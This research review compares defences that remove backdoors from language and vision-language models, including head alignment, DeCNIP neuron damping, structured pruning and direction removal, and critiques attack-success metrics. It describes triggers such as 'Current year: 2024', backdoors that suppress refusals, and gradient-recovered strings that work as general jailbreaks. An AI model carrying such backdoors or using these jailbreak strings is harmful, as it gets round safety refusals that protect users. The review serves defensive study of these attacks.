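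Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, suspect the opposite kind of head. They found that triggers make the attention patterns of different heads more alike. In a Llama-2 model with a BadNets-style backdoor, the 99th percentile of similarity between pairs of heads was 0.915 on clean inputs and 0.992 on triggered ones, where 1 means identical patterns. In their explanation, many heads attend to the trigger because it alone is enough to decide the answer, whereas on clean text heads attend to different things.

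They combine similarity with G, each head's first-order Taylor score:

safety = 1 − [α · (highest similarity to any other head) + (1 − α) · G / (largest G)]

The method flags heads whose safety score is below a threshold of at most 0.5. When α is 0.5, a head with a similarity of 0.98 and a relative gradient of 0.8 scores 0.11, so it is flagged. At the same α, a head with no gradient scores at least 0.5 whatever its similarity, so it can never be flagged. These are the heads that Chapagain and colleagues would prune first.

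The two premises can both be true because they concern different inputs. Chapagain and colleagues compute gradients on clean sentences, while Jin and colleagues propose waiting until an incoming input makes the heads unusually similar, then using that input to identify suspect heads. A head that does little on clean text may be very sensitive when the trigger appears. By waiting for an attack, the defender gets a triggered input, which most defences lack, but computing the gradient also requires a label, which an incoming message doesn't have.

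Jin and colleagues train each suspicious attention head to match the average attention pattern of the safe heads, instead of pruning it. They then fine-tune the model with a learning rate 40 times lower for suspicious heads than for safe ones. The table shows average attack success rates, calculated from the individual results for five attacks on two classification tasks, with clean accuracy in brackets. Maximum-entropy fine-tuning, which doesn't try to find backdoor heads, first trains the model to make uncertain predictions.

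| Repair | BERT | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.9% (90.1%) | 82.9% (82.5%) |
| Fine-Pruning | 29.8% (88.7%) | 45.0% (79.2%) |
| PURE | 25.6% (88.2%) | 38.4% (79.8%) |
| Maximum-entropy fine-tuning | 21.0% (89.3%) | 25.4% (80.6%) |
| Head alignment | 16.0% (89.4%) | 24.0% (82.1%) |

Alignment did best, but on Llama-2 its attack success rate was barely lower than that of maximum-entropy fine-tuning. On BERT, alignment without fine-tuning cut attack success to 19.8% and clean accuracy to 82.5%, so the suspicious heads also helped the model handle clean inputs correctly. Jin and colleagues didn't try aligning randomly chosen heads, which would have shown how much the safety score contributes.

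PURE did worst against triggers that are a sentence structure or a style. It is based on the behavior of attention heads that concentrate on the trigger, which *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes in backdoored models. Jin and colleagues attribute PURE's weaker results to the fact that these triggers have no single token for attention to concentrate on.

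### Does the backdoor lie in the heads at all?

*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) made single attention heads attend equally to all preceding tokens. In the layers most important to the backdoor, this reduced attack success by 38.2% to 60.2%, depending on the trigger. An older study of very small models, *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023), instead found that the feed-forward blocks mattered most. The backdoor needed the attention heads, but they could be left unchanged from the clean model.

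These findings are compatible. A head that passes information about the prompt's words to later layers will also pass on information about the trigger, so disabling the head weakens the backdoor even if the attacker never changed that head. Such a head is a poor candidate for pruning because the model depends on it for ordinary text.

High gradients can mislead in a similar way. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines learned features instead of neurons, in models that switch to answering in French when they see a trigger. In late layers, a feature can have a high gradient score because it helps the model write French, even though changing the feature doesn't control the backdoor.

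### Damping the neurons that a recovered trigger changes

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, work on feed-forward blocks in models that generate open-ended text. Their method, DeCNIP, targets backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests. It estimates trigger-activated change from a trigger that the defender reconstructs:

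1. **Find a trigger.** Start with three exclamation marks and replace tokens one at a time, using gradients to choose replacements. The aim is a string that makes the model respond to harmful prompts as it does to benign ones.
2. **Compare activations.** Average each neuron's activation over benign prompts and over harmful prompts, and take the midpoint as its normal value. Then average its activation over harmful prompts with the recovered trigger.
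3. **Select neurons.** Flag a neuron if both values are positive and the trigger raises its activation by more than η and by more than a fraction λ of the normal value. In parts of the block without an activation function, also flag it if its sign changes and the difference exceeds η.
4. **Damp them.** Multiply the selected neurons' weights by 0.1.

With η = 1 and λ = 0.25, a neuron that rises from 2.0 to 3.2 qualifies. One that rises from 8.0 to 9.5 doesn't, because the increase is only 19%. A neuron that falls from 4.0 to 0.5 doesn't qualify either. The criterion could therefore miss neurons that matter in this kind of attack, since a trigger might work by suppressing neurons that make the model refuse.

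The defender needs 50 harmful prompts, 100 benign ones and a way to recognise harmful answers, but no poisoned data. In the tests, the defender had additional advantages. Li and colleagues kept a recovered string only if its success rate reached 90% of the original trigger's, which a real defender couldn't check. They also took the defender's harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, the collection they had used to implant the backdoors, although the 712 test prompts came from elsewhere.

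The recovered triggers were mostly gibberish, such as "bear.Inject tactic" where the original was "Current year: 2024". They worked about as well as the originals, but this may be because they were general jailbreaks, strings that make a model comply whether or not it has a backdoor. In *ToxScreen*'s tests, three gradient-based searches never recovered the planted trigger and found general jailbreaks instead.

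Across five models and four attacks, DeCNIP reduced average attack success with the recovered triggers from 65.2% to 3.4%. The paper prints the latter figure as 2.9%, but two of its model averages don't match the individual results. It also reports 2.5% for the original triggers, but it's unclear whether those triggers were also used to select the neurons. If they were, the 2.5% assumes a defender who already knows the original triggers. On a larger model, Llama-2-70B, attack success fell from 56.5% to 7.3%.

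The next table shows averages over the four attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. HumanEval is the share of programming problems the model solves on the first attempt, MT-Bench scores conversations out of 10, and the Alpaca score measures helpfulness on everyday instructions.

| Repair | Attack success | HumanEval | MT-Bench | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.1% | 48.99% | 7.89 | 73.9% |
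| "Pruning" | 37.0% | 2.23% | 7.04 | 67.2% |
| "grad" | 50.1% | 12.40% | 2.97 | 73.4% |
| Safety fine-tuning | 52.7% | 30.92% | 7.53 | 68.9% |
| DeCNIP | 0.5% | 47.58% | 7.24 | 72.4% |

The baseline labelled "grad" is Chapagain and colleagues' gradient-based head pruning. They built it for a classifier, so Li and colleagues adapted it to open-ended text by rebuilding its training data from JailbreakBench. Fine-tuning on such a narrow set of prompts could damage programming ability regardless of which heads the method removed. "Pruning" is Sun and colleagues' general compression method, which was not designed to remove backdoors. It ranks individual weights by their size and the size of their inputs. This is meant to preserve the model's existing behavior, which may include the backdoor. Beating these two baselines is therefore weak evidence that DeCNIP finds backdoor neurons better than a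 method built for that purpose would.

The measured loss of utility also depends on the benchmark. The "grad" baseline hardly affected the Alpaca score but cut the MT-Bench score by more than half, while compression pruning nearly eliminated programming ability and left conversation fairly good. Reporting only one of these benchmarks could make either repair look harmless. The Alpaca scores need extra caution because the paper reports identical scores for PURE and an unrelated defence on all four attacks on this model.

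DeCNIP changes only about 0.1% of neurons, but those neurons are far from dispensable. In a test on one of the attacks, deleting them completely gave the following results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Share of weight kept | Attack success | HumanEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full pruning) | 0.14% | 0.49% | 2.31 |
| 0.01 | 0.27% | 4.51% | 3.99 |
| 0.1 (default) | 0.97% | 47.92% | 6.99 |
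| 0.5 | 15.28% | 48.76% | 7.50 |
| 1 (no change) | 86.53% | 48.90% | 7.89 |

Despite its name, the method works only because it damps the selected neurons instead of fully pruning them. The clean task depends on these neurons, so a binary mask would have ruined the model. This dependence may arise because a fixed threshold η favours neurons with large activations, which may matter for any input. Damping 0.1% of neurons at random, or the 0.1% with the largest activations, would help to test this, but Li and colleagues report neither.

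The right amount of damping also varies between models. On Qwen3-8B, keeping 0.1 of the weight left attack success at 4.7%, but keeping 0.25 left it at 41.7%. The HumanEval score was 79% in both cases, so a defender measuring only programming ability couldn't have told the two settings apart.

### Some backdoors are easier to localise than others

*ToxScreen* tested whether backdoors occupy fewer components than general abilities do. It separately removed attention heads, feed-forward layers, the smallest weights across the whole model, the smallest weights within each layer, and random weights, each at 0%, 10%, 50% and 90% sparsity. None of these strategies used a score designed to find backdoors, so the experiment doesn't test how well a defender could rank components for removal.

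General ability is the score on MMLU, a knowledge test with four options per question, so guessing gives about 0.25. The table shows averages for the two kinds of backdoor.

| Backdoor and pruning | Attack success | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests, unpruned | 21% | about 0.58 |
| 50% of heads removed | 10% | 0.43–0.45 |
| 50% of feed-forward layers removed | 7% | 0.43–0.45 |
| 50% of single weights removed, whole model | 2% | 0.30 |
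| Negative tone, unpruned | 46% | 0.58 |
| 50% structured pruning | 26% | 0.44 |
| 90% pruning | 61–81% | 0.24 |

For the backdoor that suppresses refusals, *ToxScreen* concludes that structured pruning harmed the attack more than general ability, since the model kept about 75% of its MMLU score. But guessing alone would score about 0.25 on MMLU. Above that level, the model kept only 55% to 61% of its score, while the attack kept 48% of its success after head removal and 33% after feed-forward removal. Pruning still harmed the attack more, but the difference was small when heads were removed. The attack's success rate before pruning was also low, at 21%, because the average includes models in which the backdoor barely worked.

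Structured pruning weakened the negative-tone backdoor and general knowledge about equally, leaving 57% of the attack's success and about 58% of the knowledge above guessing. The backdoor was therefore at least as spread out as general ability. This may be because tone affects many word choices, whereas whether the model answers or refuses may be determined near the start of the response.

At 90% sparsity, the negative-tone attack appeared to become stronger, although pruning had destroyed the model's knowledge. *ToxScreen* interprets this as the backdoor persisting and sometimes growing. The increase may instead be a measurement error, because the language model that judged whether each response was strongly negative may have misjudged the output of a badly damaged model. Applying the same judge to responses to untriggered prompts at 90% sparsity would help separate the two explanations.

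### Removing directions instead of neurons

If a backdoor is spread across many neurons, a defender can try to remove a pattern that runs through all of them. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* does this for models that answer questions about images or write captions. The defender has the public pretrained weights W₀, the suspect weights W and a few clean examples. The method, OrthoPurify, works as follows:

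1. Subtract W₀ from W to get the update that fine-tuning made.
2. Fine-tune the pretrained model for eight steps on 64 clean examples to get a rough benign update.
3. Find the ten main directions of each update.
4. Select directions in the suspect update that lie more than 50° from the benign ones.
5. Remove those directions from the suspect update:

W_new = W − (W − W₀)DDᵀ

Each column of D is a selected direction, which is a pattern of inputs to the layer. The formula undoes the changes fine-tuning made to every neuron's response to these patterns, and leaves responses to other patterns unchanged. Pruning a neuron removes its response to all patterns.

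The study adapted three neuron-pruning methods for comparison. The table shows average attack success over six attacks, calculated from the individual results.

| Repair | LLaVA-1.5, captions | LLaVA-1.5, questions | Qwen3-VL, captions | Qwen3-VL, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.0% | 97.5% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| Fine-Pruning | 26.9% | 47.2% | 43.7% | 51.9% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 53.4% | 53.2% | 99.1% | 98.6% |
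| Channel Lipschitzness Pruning | 32.0% | 49.8% | 97.6% | 97.7% |
| Removing directions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Removing directions lowered average clean performance by less than one point in three of the four settings and raised it in the fourth. The neuron-based methods gave inconsistent results. On LLaVA captions, for example, Fine-Pruning cut the success rate of the BadNets attack to 0.6% but left that of Blend at 86.9%.

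This is the strongest evidence so far that directions can be better units for repair than neurons, but the comparison is uneven. OrthoPurify uses the pretrained weights to isolate what fine-tuning changed, while the neuron scores don't use them. A fairer test would use a neuron-pruning method that also has access to these changes and can undo them neuron by neuron.

The proposed explanation is also incomplete. Removing the selected directions stopped the attacks, but keeping only those directions mostly didn't reproduce them, so the backdoor also relies on directions that serve the clean task. The other defences all preserved at least 93% of the update's strength along the selected directions, yet one of them, Fine-Pruning, still stopped some attacks. A backdoor can apparently fail even when these directions stay almost intact.

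### A different refusal is not a cure

In the vision-language tests, an attack counts as successful if the model produces the phrase "you have been hacked lol". This check is simple, but the model can stop producing the phrase without going back to normal.

According to *SafeSeek* (2026), Yu and colleagues score each attention head by its average causal effect on the attacker's output, then combine the activations of the highest-scoring heads into a "backdoor vector". They can add this vector to the model's activations to strengthen the backdoor or subtract it to weaken the backdoor. Scoring the heads and building the vector both use triggered prompts, so a real defender would first have to recover the trigger.

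A later reproduction tested a backdoor that made the model reply "I am sorry. I can not help with that" whenever the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". Subtracting the vector seemed very effective on Llama-2-7B-Chat when measured by exact match, but many repaired models still refused in other words, such as "We are sorry", which exact matching counted as a success for the defence.

The reproduction therefore used a language model to sort answers into good, strange, wrong and refused. It calculated the attack's remaining effect as

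1 − (share of good answers with the trigger, after repair) / (share of good answers expected without the trigger)

On Llama-2, 30.5% of answers to triggered prompts were good after the repair, compared with an expected 65.6%. About 54% of the backdoor's effect remained (1 − 30.5/65.6), so the repair was 46% effective.

| Repair | Effectiveness by exact match | Effectiveness by good answers |
|---|---|---|
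| Subtracting the vector, Llama-2-7B | 95% | 46% |
| Subtracting the vector, Qwen2.5-7B | 75% | 28% |
| Removing 32 heads, Llama-2-7B | 30% | 1% |

The 46% figure is a best case, because it comes from layer 11, where subtraction produced the most good answers. Layer 20 scored best on exact match, but 69.5% of its responses were the single sentence "Sorry. I can not help with that." It gave only about a tenth as many good answers as layer 11, so a defender who chose the layer by exact match would have ended up with a repair that was only about 5% effective. Removing heads also made both models refuse some ordinary requests, and these refusals began at or before the point where removal started to help.

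A low attack success rate can't show that a repaired model responds properly. In the damping test on Llama-3.1, the lowest rate, 0.14%, came from the setting that left the model almost unable to program. A better evaluation depends on what the backdoor does. If it forces refusals, the repaired model should give useful answers to triggered prompts. If it suppresses refusals, the repaired model should refuse harmful requests but still answer harmless ones that contain the trigger.

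Evaluators should therefore classify responses by behavior, on prompts with and without the trigger, and count incoherent text separately. They should also check a sample by hand, since an automated judge can be wrong. In the reproduction, the judge and a human initially agreed on 256 of 280 answers. Several utility tests and a never-poisoned control model would show how much of any damage comes from the repair.

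Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many comparisons of attack success rates use measurements that aren't comparable or don't capture what researchers want to know. The figures here aren't comparable either. Chapagain and colleagues count changed labels, Li and colleagues count harmful answers that two classifiers both recognise, and the vision-language study counts outputs containing a fixed phrase. A rate of 3% in one study therefore doesn't mean that its repair worked better than one that left 10% in another.
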